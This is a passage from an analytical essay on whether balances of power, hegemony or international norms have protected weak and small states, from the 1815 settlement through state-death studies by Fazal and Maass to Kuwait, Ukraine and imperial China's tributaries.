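| Poland and Saxony, 1814–15 | Russia | A coalition, which Russian officials seem to have thought they could beat |
| Greek revolt, 1821 | Russia | Little at once, though Alexander may have feared a coalition |
| Advance on Constantinople, 1829 | Russia | None at once, but hostile alliances later |
| Belgian revolt, 1830 | Russia and Prussia | War with France, possibly with Britain on its side |
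| Egyptian attack on the Ottomans, 1833 | Russia | A European coalition, if Russia acted against the sultan's wishes |
| Syria, 1840 | France | War with the other four great powers |

Fear of resistance is enough to explain what happened in 1830, 1833 and 1840. Russia badly wanted to help the Dutch king in 1830 and mobilised troops, but they would have had to cross Prussia to reach Belgium, and the Prussians refused to fight France and four million Belgians.

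The balance of power does much less to explain what happened in 1829. Russian troops were approaching Constantinople, and the foreign minister, Nesselrode, told their commander that the affair was in his hands. Russia made peace anyway because its leaders preferred a weak Ottoman Empire to whatever might replace it. Nesselrode also warned that destroying the empire would eventually unite the other powers and bring on a general war. A defender of the balance can fairly count this as long-range deterrence, but it was mild, and a ruler like Napoleon would have ignored it.

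If Britain and Russia held a dual hegemony, they should have prevailed whenever they agreed, and each should have had its way in its own half of Europe. The crisis of 1840 fits the first prediction well. Russia's free hand in Poland fits the second, but the French invasion of Spain in 1823 does not, because Britain opposed it but did not stop it. Schroeder could say that British hegemony was latent at the time, but a theory of hegemony is difficult to disprove if it can explain every failure of the hegemon this way.

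The Crimean War is hard to explain by either balance or hegemony. Britain and France went to war with Russia in 1854, and Rendall points out that no large shift in power preceded the war. If the distribution of power had kept the peace for almost forty years, it should have continued to do so. This favours the explanations that rely on management and self-restraint, because both can fail without any change in the distribution of power.

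The evidence suggests that a small state was safest when several great powers wanted to keep one another from taking it and Britain and Russia both preferred stability. Belgium was in that position, but Cracow lay among three powers that agreed with one another, and no other power could reach it.

### The states that disappeared, 1859–1871

Two wars over Schleswig and Holstein, duchies under the Danish king, show how much Denmark's security depended on Britain and Russia. In 1848 Prussian troops entered the duchies to support a German revolt. Britain and Russia both pressed Prussia to withdraw, and Denmark kept the duchies. When Prussia invaded again in 1864, Britain and Russia did not act together, and Denmark lost both. The comparison is good but not conclusive evidence for dual hegemony, because Austria's position also changed. Austria opposed Prussia's ambitions in 1850 but fought beside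 it in 1864.

The Crimean War left Russia humiliated and Austria isolated, and the two then wanted different things from the settlement. Piedmont, with French help, defeated Austria in 1859 and then absorbed Tuscany, Parma, Modena, Naples and most of the Papal States. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and annexed Hanover, Hesse-Kassel, Nassau and the free city of Frankfurt. Bavaria, Württemberg and Baden entered the new German Empire in 1871. Apart from these German and Italian states, most small states of 1815 still existed in 1914.

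Schroeder stresses that these wars were hard to start even then. In April 1859 the Piedmontese prime minister, Cavour, was about to resign because European diplomacy had frustrated his plans, when Austria rescued him by sending an ultimatum. Bismarck needed four years to bring about a war with Austria on the terms he wanted. But once the wars were over, nobody tried to reverse the results. Austria later sought an alliance with Germany, and Russia gave up a divided Germany, its best protection in the west. Schroeder considers this acceptance a fatal error in many ways, and thinks Europe should at least have regulated the unifications jointly.

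Prussia rose in a decade from the weakest of the five great powers to the strongest, at the expense of its small neighbours, and no coalition formed to stop it. This counts against the view that a balance protects the weak. The dual-hegemony account fits these events better, since the small states fell when Russia was weakened and Britain stood aside. But Russia was also angry with Austria and friendly to Prussia, so its inaction was partly a choice. Either way, the two strongest powers were no longer interested in protecting the small states that had relied on them.

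The German Confederation was also weak because its small members relied on Austria and Prussia to keep each other in check. This worked until Prussia decided to end the arrangement and was strong enough to do it. Belgium, by contrast, had guarantors on several sides, including Britain, which lay across the sea and did not want its land.

The end of these states was a loss to those who valued their own government, but many Germans and Italians welcomed unification. In 1866 the fate of such states depended largely on whether a great power spoke up for them. Hanover and Saxony both fought on Austria's side. Britain did nothing for Hanover, though the two countries had shared a king until 1837, and Prussia annexed it. Austria insisted in the peace talks that Saxony should survive, and Saxony kept its king and borders, but it had to join a new confederation under Prussia, which took control of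 its foreign policy.

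## Under which orders have small states survived?

A political scientist counting state deaths would include both Saxony and Hanover, since a state can die without losing its territory. Diplomatic historians can explain both cases in detail without showing whether weak states in general do better under one order than another. Tanisha Fazal and Matthias Maass tried to find out by compiling long lists of states and examining which conditions helped them survive.

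### Fazal's study of state death

Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) was the first systematic study of when and why states die. She counted a state as dead when it formally lost control of its foreign policy, whether peacefully, for example by joining a federation, or violently, through conquest or occupation. She took her sample from the Correlates of War project, which for years before 1920 includes only states with at least half a million people that received diplomats from Britain and France. According to Knowt's study notes on the article, the sample had 202 states, of which 50 had died, 35 of them violently.

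According to Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), a state died every three years on average from 1816 to 1945. The world then had about a third as many states as it has now, so at the same rate per state, about one would now die every year. Roughly a quarter of the states of that period died violently. But about half of all states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, as Czechoslovakia did in 1945.

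Fazal used event-history analysis, which medical researchers also use to compare how long patients survive. It produces a hazard ratio for each characteristic, the number by which that characteristic multiplies the risk of dying in a given year. According to the study notes, her ratio for violent death is about 2.4 for buffer states and about 0.06 for the years after 1945. The table starts from an assumed risk of 0.2 per cent a year for a non-buffer state before 1945. The other figures follow from that risk and her two ratios.

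| State and period | Risk of violent death per year | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Not a buffer, before 1945 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Buffer, before 1945 | 0.48% | 38% |
| Not a buffer, after 1945 | 0.012% | 1.2% |
| Buffer, after 1945 | 0.029% | 2.8% |

Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, faced more than twice the risk of not surviving that other states did. But after 1945 the risk for states fell to about one-seventeenth of its earlier level, so even buffer states were much safer than other states had been before.

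Fazal found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival, and according to the notes alliances made no clear difference either. Weakness may still be harmful. Her sample leaves out states with fewer than half a million people before 1920, so it cannot show how the very weakest fared in that period. Strong states also fight more wars, and some lose them badly. Germany and Japan were among the strongest states in 1940, and both lost control of their foreign policy in 1945. The result for alliances is also hard to interpret, because states in danger look for allies, so allied states could die as often as others even if every alliance helped.

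### Why rivals destroy the states between them

According to Fazal, buffer states are in danger because the rivals on either side cannot trust each other. Each rival would prefer the buffer to stay independent, but neither can credibly promise not to take it, so each fears that the other will do so and gain land, strength and a better position for the next war.

A simple game shows how much two rivals must trust each other to leave a buffer state alone. Each rival gets 4 points if both hold back, 3 if it invades alone, 2 if both invade, and 1 if it holds back while the other invades. If one rival thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and invading is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is more than one half. Two governments that would both prefer to leave the buffer alone will therefore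 invade it if each thinks the other probably will.

The great powers' habit of consulting one another after 1815 may have protected Belgium and Switzerland by raising *p*. But if taking the buffer is worth 5 points instead of 3, a rival does better by invading, whatever it expects the other to do, so trust cannot protect the buffer. Prussia's view of Poland in the eighteenth century was closer to this second case.

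Fazal's result is evidence against the idea that rivalry between great powers protects weak states, at least when the rivals are the weak state's neighbours. It is weaker evidence about more distant rivals, which cannot easily take the territory themselves.

One objection is that disputes over land may cause both the rivalry and the state's death. Two states that dispute a region become rivals, the state lying there becomes a buffer, and the dispute then destroys it. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, responded to Fazal by looking for territorial as well as geographic routes to state death. Douglas Lemke takes up the same objection in the chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025). If disputes over land cause most of these deaths, the ratio of 2.4 overstates the danger of rivalry itself.

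Fear of a rival can also lead a regional hegemon to take over a weak neighbour. According to the study notes, Fazal did not code the Dominican Republic as a buffer, but she similarly explained the American occupation of 1916 as a result of Washington's fear that Germany would gain a foothold in the Caribbean. The historian Nancy Mitchell argues that Germany posed little real threat there. If so, the republic lost its independence because of a rivalry that Americans largely imagined, and Germany was not close enough to help it.

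### Maass's count since 1648

Fazal's data begin in 1816, too late to cover the eighteenth-century balance of power. In a 2017 book, Maass counted small states from 1648 to 2016. Kolnberger (2024) reports Maass's main figures in *Forever small?*, a chapter on the history of Luxembourg.

| Year | Small states | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1648 | 427 | The Peace of Westphalia ends the Thirty Years' War |
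| 1813 | 77 | Napoleon's empire is about to fall |
| 1945 | 50 | The Second World War ends |
| 1973 | 106 | The Cold War divides the world between two superpowers |

Maass divided these centuries by type of international system and compared how small states did in each. He found the eighteenth-century balance of power fairly accommodating to them. The concert of the later nineteenth century, which he calls collective hegemony, was the worst for small states, and the bipolar Cold War was the best.

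Maass's totals combine the survival of small states with the creation of new ones, so they can rise even when survival rates fall. Suppose two systems each start with 100 small states. In the first, 20 die and 60 new ones appear, while in the second, 5 die and none appear. The first ends with 140 and the second with 95, but an existing small state would have been safer in the second. Most of the increase after 1945 came from decolonisation. Maass's figures therefore show that the Cold War favoured the creation of small states, but they are weaker evidence that existing small states were safe.

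Rivalry between the superpowers may have helped create the new states. Kolnberger points out that both sides accepted the right of colonies to independence, whatever their size, and then competed for the support of even the tiniest through means ranging from development aid to proxy war. But Britain, France and the Netherlands came out of the Second World War too weak to hold large empires against determined opposition, and many of their colonies would probably have become independent anyway.

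Maass's low opinion of the concert is compatible with Schroeder's high one because they have different decades in mind. Schroeder praised the years from 1815 to 1848. Maass's worst period includes the unification of Germany and Italy, when the great powers had stopped managing such questions together. Anyone who calls the whole century a concert will blame the concert for losses that followed its breakdown.

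### Was the eighteenth century good for small states?

Maass and Schroeder do disagree about the eighteenth century. Maass argues in *Power politics and small state survival* that the balance of power let small states survive in historically large numbers, although its purpose was to restrain large states' ambitions and preserve multiple sovereign states, not to protect every state or keep the peace. Schroeder thought the same balance victimised weaker states.

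Much of the gap between Maass and Schroeder comes from what each counts. Most of Maass's 427 small states were German principalities, bishoprics, abbeys, counties and free cities, and each counts equally in the total. Poland had more than ten million people before the first partition, but its disappearance removed only one state. Schroeder cared about how states treated one another, so Poland's fate, the repeated invasions of Saxony and the plan to exchange Bavaria mattered more to him than the survival of several hundred small states that no great power had yet made the effort to take.

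The small German states also had a protection that had little to do with the balance, because they belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, which had courts, a common body of law and an elected emperor. Maass describes the Empire as a defensive organisation with the beginnings of collective security, in which all members are supposed to defend any one of them. The Empire probably lasted only because France, Prussia and others would not let Austria turn it into an Austrian state. The small German states therefore had the balance and the Empire at the same time, and we can't tell from their survival which of the two protected them. Poland was outside the Empire and had only the balance.

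A more basic difficulty, Kolnberger argues, is that many of these units were not states in the modern sense. Before the nineteenth century, rulers treated land as family property, and he thinks dynasties disappeared more often than the lands they ruled. The duke of Burgundy seized Luxembourg from its duchess in the 1440s. The duchy later passed to the Habsburgs, then to their Spanish branch in 1556 and to Austria in 1714, and officials in as many as three capitals shared its administration. Luxembourg kept its name and local institutions throughout. By Fazal's definition it was not a state in those centuries, because it did not control its own foreign policy.

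The choice of dates matters even more. Maass's total fell by 350 (82 per cent) between 1648 and 1813, and Kolnberger places most of the loss after 1789. If the balance of power ended with the French Revolution, its record on survival is excellent. Schroeder's main book covers 1763 to 1848, and he regarded the wars against France as a product of eighteenth-century politics rather than an interruption of it. The settlement of 1803 supports him. France had annexed the left bank of the Rhine, and the German princes who lost land there took over more than a hundred church territories and free cities as compensation. Frederick II and Catherine II had used the same method in Poland thirty years earlier.

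*War Did Make States*, by Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues, compares historical borders with records of wars from 1490 to 1790 and finds that warfare played a crucial part in the territorial expansion of European states. A balance of power can keep any one state from conquering the rest and still allow several larger states to grow at their neighbours' expense.

Taken together, the evidence supports Maass on bare survival before the 1790s and Schroeder on almost everything else that a weak state might want.

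### Why did states nearly stop conquering one another after 1945?

Violent state death became much rarer after 1945, and the cause of that decline matters more to this dispute than any other finding in the counts. Fazal's exceptions include North Vietnam's conquest of South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which other states reversed. She also counts some occupations as violent deaths, including those of Afghanistan and Iraq after the American invasions of 2001 and 2003, although the United States did not want their territory and did not change their borders. The United States was thus responsible for two of the few violent state deaths in the decades when it had no equal.

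In *State Death* (2007), Fazal nonetheless gives the United States much of the credit for the decline, arguing that Washington imposed a norm against conquest on the rest of the world. For hundreds of years, governments had regarded war as a lawful way to settle disputes. Hathaway and Patrick (2025), in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, date the change from the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, whose members renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The winners of the Second World War wrote the principle into the United Nations Charter, which forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity. By then the United States had finished its own expansion, regarded quarrels over land as a main cause of world wars, and was strong enough to make others take the rule seriously. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational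 to the World Order* likewise attributes the ban's survival to American security commitments.

If this is right, it is the best evidence that hegemony protects the weak. But several other things changed at almost the same time. The United States dropped the first atomic bombs in August 1945, two months after governments signed the Charter. Within a few years the world had two superpowers, trade was recovering fast and the colonial empires were breaking up. Comparing the years before and after 1945 measures the combined effect of all these changes. Separating their effects requires evidence from within the postwar period, such as what happened when one condition ended and the others continued.

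During the Cold War, borders may have held because each superpower had reason to keep the other's friends from expanding. That balance had ended by 1991, but recognised states did not begin to disappear by conquest in the two decades after the Soviet Union collapsed. Bipolarity may have helped to establish the habit of leaving borders alone, but states kept to that habit after bipolarity ended.

Nuclear weapons explain well why the great powers have not fought another general war, a kind of war that had been especially deadly for small states. Schultz (2025) observes in *Holding the World Together?* that forcible border changes before 1945 tended to cluster around the two world wars, so eight decades without a third would have saved many states even if nothing else had changed. But the absence of a third world war cannot be the full explanation, because according to the study notes, Fazal's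 main results held when she left out the state deaths of the Second World War. Nuclear weapons also explain little about most of Africa and Latin America, where neighbours left weak states in existence even though few of those states had a nuclear ally.

Trade gives a country less reason to conquer, because it can buy oil, metals and grain instead of seizing the places that produce them. Much of a modern economy also lies in skills and services that an army cannot carry off. Schultz cites research showing that richer states and those less dependent on natural resources make fewer claims to territory. But trade was already extensive in 1913, and three decades of conquest followed. Conquest then declined too abruptly after 1945 for trade alone to have caused the change.

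Ruling hostile people has probably become harder as well. Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of whether a dead state comes back, and few occupiers have achieved their long-term political aims. The political scientist Peter Liberman disputes how far resistance deters a ruthless conqueror. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), he showed that Nazi Germany extracted large sums from occupied Western Europe despite the hostility of its people. Resistance therefore probably deters governments less if they are willing to use mass repression.

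Weak states also upheld the rule themselves. Most new African states inherited borders that Europeans had drawn across the lands of several peoples, and their leaders saw that one successful claim could encourage dozens of others. In the 1960s they agreed through the Organization of African Unity to keep the colonial borders. Martin Kimani, Kenya's ambassador to the United Nations, recalled in 2022 that they had agreed to "settle for the borders that we inherited". Schultz reports the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst's view that the United States was not needed to create or maintain this arrangement. In Latin America, no country reopened a previously settled border during the Second World War, even as the rules collapsed elsewhere.

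Such agreements are easier to keep among states of similar strength. According to an essay on LSE's blog (2024), vulnerable states supported China when Japan invaded in 1931 because they hoped the same principle would protect them from Germany and other threats. They lost faith in the rules after Britain and France failed to stand up for Ethiopia against Italy in 1935.

Lemke questions whether state deaths declined generally. His *How States Die* uses a wider definition of the state and counts Somalia's collapse in 1991 as a death. According to a short review by Gleditsch, he also includes groups that hold territory without recognition, such as Somaliland. In *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter that covers only the developing world, he found that unrecognised groups there were less likely to die after 1945, but recognised states were not. A rule among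 recognised states should produce the opposite pattern. Conquest may still have become rarer, because a state such as Somalia can collapse without an invader. But the result suggests that much of the decline in state deaths occurred in the richer part of the world, and that a norm protecting states from their neighbours may do little for those that collapse from within.

### Small seizures of land

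In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) collected new data on attempts at conquest and found that attempts to conquer entire states became rare, but attempts to seize parts of them remained far more common than earlier researchers had thought. If a rule against taking territory had stopped conquest, states should have stopped taking small pieces as well.

Altman found that the method of conquest changed after 1945. Before then, a government that wanted territory often started a war and tried to occupy a large area. Since then, governments have more often seized a small area quickly and tried to avoid a war, a strategy known as the fait accompli. The attacker looks for land with few people and no garrison, and gambles that the owner will not think it worth fighting for. Altman concludes that the real constraint on states is the fear that aggression will lead to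 war, and that most of the evidence that the norm against conquest had an effect disappears under his new data. In his view, conquest changed because war declined, and the decline of war needs a separate explanation.

Altman later extended the data in a book, *Taking Territory*. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and finds that miscalculated seizures of this kind set off many of the wars since 1945. The value of the land often explains little about why states seize it. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee 2022) argues that states often seize small areas to be seen seizing them, and traces many attempts to officers who hope to advance their careers.

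Fazal can reply that the norm is strongest when a state's survival is at stake, because other governments care much more about the extinction of a state than about the loss of an empty island. Both positions fit the pattern of few large conquests and many small ones. But Altman's data show that the norm is not a general respect for borders. A weak state that relies on it may survive and still lose a valley or an island to a neighbour that correctly guesses how little the weak state's friends will do.

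### Kuwait, 1990–91

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990 was the clearest test of the rival explanations. The Iraqi army overran the country within two days, and later that month Iraq declared Kuwait its nineteenth province. The United Nations Security Council demanded a withdrawal and in November authorised member states to use force. An American-led coalition began bombing in January 1991, launched a ground attack on 24 February and drove the Iraqis out within days, ending an occupation of about seven months.

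The norm against conquest, trade and the prospect of ruling unwilling subjects all failed to deter Iraq from invading Kuwait. Kuwait was small, flat and full of oil, so it was one of the few places where conquest was still profitable. Nuclear weapons played little part, since Iraq had none and no nuclear power had promised to use its own to defend Kuwait. A stronger state that was willing to fight saved Kuwait, and the norm helped that state find allies and legal authority.

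Iraq had long bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union, but by 1990 Moscow could not protect it and voted with Washington in the Security Council. Ten years earlier, an American attack on a Soviet client would have carried a much greater risk of a superpower war. The rescue of Kuwait therefore supports the case for hegemony, but the United States had strong reasons to act besides enforcing the rule against conquest. Iraq and Kuwait together held about a fifth of the world's known oil reserves, and Iraqi troops stood on the border of Saudi Arabia.

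The United States had acted very differently over East Timor, a former Portuguese colony of little strategic value to it. Indonesia invaded in December 1975, nine days after the Timorese declared independence. The United States valued Indonesia as an anti-communist partner and did not oppose the invasion. Few states had recognized East Timor, which made it easier to ignore, but the contrast with Kuwait suggests that a hegemon enforces the rule against conquest mainly where it has other reasons to care.

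### Ukraine since 2014

Ukraine is weak relative to Russia, though it is far from small. In early 2014 Russian troops without insignia took control of Crimea, and Russia annexed it that March with hardly any fighting. This was a fait accompli of the kind Altman describes, though a very bold one, since Crimea had about two million people and Ukrainian garrisons. Western governments responded with limited sanctions. Fazal thinks this weak response probably encouraged Russian president Vladimir Putin to go further.

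In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine from several directions and sent a column towards Kyiv. It withdrew from the north after about five weeks but kept fighting in the east and south. That September it declared four more provinces Russian, although it did not fully control them. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, describes the norm against conquest as a crumbling pillar.

Several of the supposed restraints failed together when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia had signed the UN Charter and stood to lose its large gas trade with Europe. Ukraine had given up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Because Russia had nuclear weapons, NATO governments would not send their own forces to fight it, whereas an American-led coalition had fought Iraq to free Kuwait. A weak state attacked by a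 great power is thus much less likely to be rescued as Kuwait was.

Ukrainian resistance did more than any norm to preserve the state, which supports those who stress how hard it is to conquer a hostile people. But the Ukrainians could not have fought for long without foreign weapons and money. Western governments supplied these partly to uphold the norm and partly to weaken a rival, a motive that Taylor and Hume would have recognised. The norm did affect what other states were willing to say, since 141 members of the United Nations condemned the invasion in March 2022 and only five voted against. CNAS (2025) sees some influence of the norm even in Moscow's language, because Putin called the war a "special military operation" and claimed self-defence.

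Ukraine also fits Fazal's account of buffer states. Almendron's *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* places it between NATO members and Russia, in a position like Poland's or that of Korea in 1905. The resemblance is imperfect because no NATO member was preparing to annex Ukraine. Ukraine's government wanted to join the alliance, and Russia treated this as a threat.

American support became less certain after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. Schultz notes that Trump suggested Ukraine should cede territory to end the war and mused about annexing Canada and Greenland. In his first term, he had recognised Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara. If the norm against conquest depends on American enforcement, as Fazal argues, a change in American preferences endangers it as much as a loss of American power would. In December 2025,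 CNAS judged that Russia had yet to be truly punished. Fazal thinks a limited conquest that other states accepted could do more lasting damage to the norm than a larger one they rejected.

Schultz is less alarmed, because most borders no longer depend on an enforcer. He estimates that 80 per cent of neighbouring pairs of states in 2025 had never had a territorial dispute or had settled their latest one at least twenty years earlier. Only 24 pairs, about 7 per cent, had an active dispute in which they had used or threatened force in the previous twenty years. New disputes are very rare between neighbours that have gone twenty years without one. People on both sides of an old border have usually adapted to it, and their governments would lose trade and gain little by contesting it. His figures suggest that weaker American enforcement would endanger a limited number of states, especially neighbours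 of Russia and China, long before it endangered most of the world.

### Whom the counts leave out

Many weak polities outside Europe never entered the Correlates of War list because, before 1920, a state needed British and French diplomats in its capital to qualify. Fazal finds that African and Asian states without such missions were more likely to die than those with them. Britain made treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab in India but never opened diplomatic missions there, and it later annexed all three. The list therefore omits many of the states that the great powers had marked for conquest.

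Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths compiled the International System(s) Dataset to correct this. They did not require states to host British and French diplomats and set a much lower population threshold, which added well over a hundred states, most of them in Africa and Asia. *Before Colonization*, a review of their later book in Asian Review of Books, reports that the number of states fell after their starting point of 1816–20. Dagestan lasted from 1834 to 1859 and Herat from 1829 to 1863. Others, from Fiji to Korea and Cambodia, lost their statehood and regained it when colonial rule ended.

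Weak polities worldwide fared terribly in the century after 1815, although small states in Europe were unusually secure for much of it. The same governments were often responsible for both. Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia guaranteed Belgium's independence in 1839, and by 1885 all of them, with Germany in Prussia's place, had accepted the Belgian king's claim to an enormous territory in the Congo. An order among great powers can protect the weak states they recognise and also help the powers divide the rest peacefully among themselves.

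Recognition continued to matter after 1945. In 1948 India took over Hyderabad, a princely state with some sixteen million people, and in 1950 Chinese troops entered Tibet. Both had governed themselves in many respects, but neither was widely recognized, so lists of states that died usually omit them.

The counts also treat states with little freedom as survivors. Soviet troops installed a new government in Hungary in 1956, but the Soviet Union claimed no Hungarian land, and Hungary is counted as a survivor. According to the study notes, Fazal's main results did not change when she added the Soviet satellites to the deaths. But that check tests her explanation of why states die and does not measure how much freedom the survivors had.

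Secure borders can even make life worse for the people inside them. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who found that rulers with no fear of invasion can neglect their armies and institutions. Zaire's dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, could focus on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend its borders. The sociologist Ann Hironaka has shown that the norm also contributed to very long civil wars, because outsiders who could no longer annex a weak neighbour instead backed one side in its internal fighting, as South Africa did in Angola in the 1980s.

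Neither Fazal nor Maass directly compared hegemony with a balance of power. Fazal distinguished buffer states, which lie between rivals, from all other states, but the others include some with a single dominant neighbour and some with no strong neighbour. Maass classified whole systems, so he grouped Poland with Portugal under a balance of power and Hungary with India under bipolarity. A direct test would have to record, for each weak state in each year, whether one power dominated its neighbourhood and whether another power could reach it in time to help.

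Three Asian states show how hard the coding would be. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to respect the independence of its central river basin, and Siam survived, though it gave up large outlying territories to both. Korea lay between China, Russia and Japan, and Japan annexed it in 1910 after defeating the other two. Afghanistan lay between Russia and British India. Its emirs governed the country, but Britain controlled its foreign policy from 1879 to 1919, so by Fazal's definition the state was dead for those forty years.

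## What stops a hegemon from abusing the weak?

Britain left Afghanistan's emirs to govern at home largely because ruling the country directly would have taken too many soldiers and too much money. When a British garrison of about 4,500 soldiers retreated from Kabul in January 1842 with 12,000 civilians, Afghan attacks and the cold killed most of them. Few weak states can make themselves this hard to rule, so the rest need something else to restrain the dominant power.

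Waltz doubted that anything except a rival of similar strength could reliably restrain a hegemon. "Unbalanced power, whoever wields it, is a potential danger to others", he wrote in 2000, when the United States had no equal. Good intentions did not reassure him, because a powerful state defines peace and justice to its own liking. He also thought that a state facing no serious threats becomes capricious. During the Cold War, allies could count on American protection because protecting them served American security. But in Bosnia in the 1990s, the United States did little until Senator Robert Dole made the war an issue in the coming presidential election. If Waltz is right, weak states under a hegemon risk neglect as well as abuse.

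Schroeder thought that a leading power can make its hegemony last by managing other states without ruling them, but ruins itself if it tries to rule them. Just before the Iraq war, he predicted that an American bid for empire in the Middle East would fail and wreck a hegemony that might have been durable and beneficial.

Schroeder offered his historical lessons without proof, and even if they are true, a hegemon's ruin may come too late to help the weak, as Napoleon's did for Venice. Schroeder also said that nobody could tell when an American empire would fail, and a ruler who expects to leave office before then has little reason to worry about it. Weak states need a restraint that works before the abuse happens, and scholars have proposed several.

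### Binding institutions

One proposal is that a hegemon restrains itself through institutions. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry sought to explain why America's alliances had survived the Soviet collapse, and argued that realists had overlooked how institutions bind their members. In *After Victory* (2001), he developed this argument into a theory of how the winners of great wars use their power.

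A state that has just won a great war knows that its lead will shrink. It wants to lock in favourable rules while it is strong, and would rather have others accept them than have to enforce them. Weaker states fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them. The winner can therefore agree to limits on its power in exchange for the others accepting its leadership. Institutions make this bargain believable because they commit the winner to consult, give the others regular access to its officials, and become harder to leave as more plans depend on them. Ikenberry thought democracies were best able to make such commitments, because outsiders can watch their debates and lobby their politicians. *Crisis of the Old Order*, the opening chapter of his later book on American leadership, describes the Western powers as binding themselves together after 1945 in pacts of mutual restraint.

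France tested the bargain in 1966, when President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's joint command and told the United States to remove its troops from France within about a year. The United States objected but complied. Waltz pointed out that France's departure did not tilt the balance between the superpowers, so Washington could tolerate it. But Hungary mattered even less to that balance, and the Soviet Union invaded it rather than let it leave the Soviet bloc. The comparison supports Ikenberry, though France was also a nuclear power and much harder to coerce.

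The bargain broke down in 1971, when it became expensive for the United States. Under the monetary system agreed at Bretton Woods in 1944, foreign governments could exchange dollars for American gold. President Richard Nixon ended that right in August 1971 and put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports, without consulting the allies. Waltz saw this as typical because he thought institutions survive in their original form only while they serve their strongest members. He also saw NATO's survival after 1991 as a sign of American power. In 1991 an American official warned European governments in writing not to form independent positions on defence. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's account of how victors behave but doubted that institutions effectively limit a hegemon's power.

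Institutions also protect members much better than outsiders. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. The United States had offered Turkey billions of dollars and badly wanted a northern front, but it accepted the refusal. It then invaded Iraq without the Security Council resolution that its British ally had sought.

### Protection in exchange for obedience

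In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), Lake explains restraint as part of a contract. A dominant state supplies order and security, and subordinate states comply with its wishes and give it authority over some of their decisions. They obey partly because they believe its authority is legitimate, and ruling by force alone would take more resources, so the dominant state has a reason not to exploit them. His account of the Dominican Republic illustrates this bargain.

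He measured subordination to the United States using observable indicators. The security indicators were the number of American troops in a country relative to its population, and whether the country had allies that were not also American allies. A country with many American troops for its population and no independent alliances scored high. The economic indicators were trade dependence on the United States and whether the country tied its currency to the dollar. The data run from 1950 to 2000, according to *Rules and Enforcement*, a course text on his method.

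Lake found that subordinate states spent a significantly smaller share of GDP on defence than other states. He concluded that they had traded some of their sovereignty for protection. In his book, he also found that subordinate states were more open to trade and more likely to join American-led wars.

Low defence spending is evidence that a state feels protected from others, but not that the hegemon treats it well. Some of the spending was also low because the hegemon wanted it low. Japan, for example, adopted its pacifist constitution under American occupation. Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen (2015) found that states tended to spend more on defence when more American troops were deployed in their region, but that this effect shrank as a state hosted more of the troops itself. In NATO, hosting troops strengthened the link, which suggests that allies there were adding to a joint effort rather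 than relying on the Americans.

In *Regional hierarchy*, Lake expected regions under a single dominant state to be more peaceful. Central America is an awkward case for this view because the United States has dominated it for over a century, and Waltz found little evidence of American self-restraint there.

The exchange also leads the weak party to disarm. A state that has saved money on its army for fifty years has little to resist with if its protector demands more in return for protection.

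### Korea and Vietnam beside imperial China

A hegemon may also hold back because it wants others to recognise its rank and can get them to do so without conquest. David Kang argues in *East Asia Before the West* (2010) that China treated the states most like it this way. Korean and Vietnamese rulers sent tribute missions to the emperor, used his calendar in their dealings with him and asked him to confirm their succession. In return, China recognised them as legitimate, allowed them to trade and usually left them to govern themselves. All three states had officials trained in the same Confucian texts, so they agreed on what each rank required.

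Kang counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841. Ming China invaded Vietnam in 1406 and held it for twenty years, and Japan invaded Korea in 1592. China sent armies to help Korea and withdrew them after the Japanese left. A small state beside a great power in Europe could seldom expect such treatment during the same centuries. China fought the peoples of the northern steppe much more often, which Kang attributes to their rejection of Chinese ideas of rank.

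Critics think Kang mistakes the effects of power for the effects of culture. Yuan-kang Wang, in *Harmony and War* (2011), found that Chinese dynasties tended to attack when they were strong and defend when they were weak, whatever their Confucian officials advised. Kang's count of two wars also leaves out some violence against Korea. The Manchus invaded it in 1627 and again in 1636, and its king had to surrender and send his sons as hostages. Kang can answer that the Manchus had not yet conquered China, but they attacked Korea because it stayed loyal to the Ming, the hegemon they would replace.

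The history of Vietnam partly supports each side. The Ming justified their invasion by the rules of rank, because a usurper had taken the Vietnamese throne and deceived the emperor about it. They then annexed the country, which the rules did not require. A long rebellion led by Lê Lợi drove them out in 1427, and he afterwards sent tribute and eventually received recognition. In 1789 another Vietnamese ruler, Quang Trung, routed a Chinese army near Hanoi and promptly asked the emperor to confirm his title, which the emperor did. Vietnamese rulers evidently thought that formal submission made further attacks less likely. It gave a beaten emperor a way to stop fighting without losing face, but it worked best after the Vietnamese had shown that they could make conquest difficult.

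### When is resistance expensive enough?

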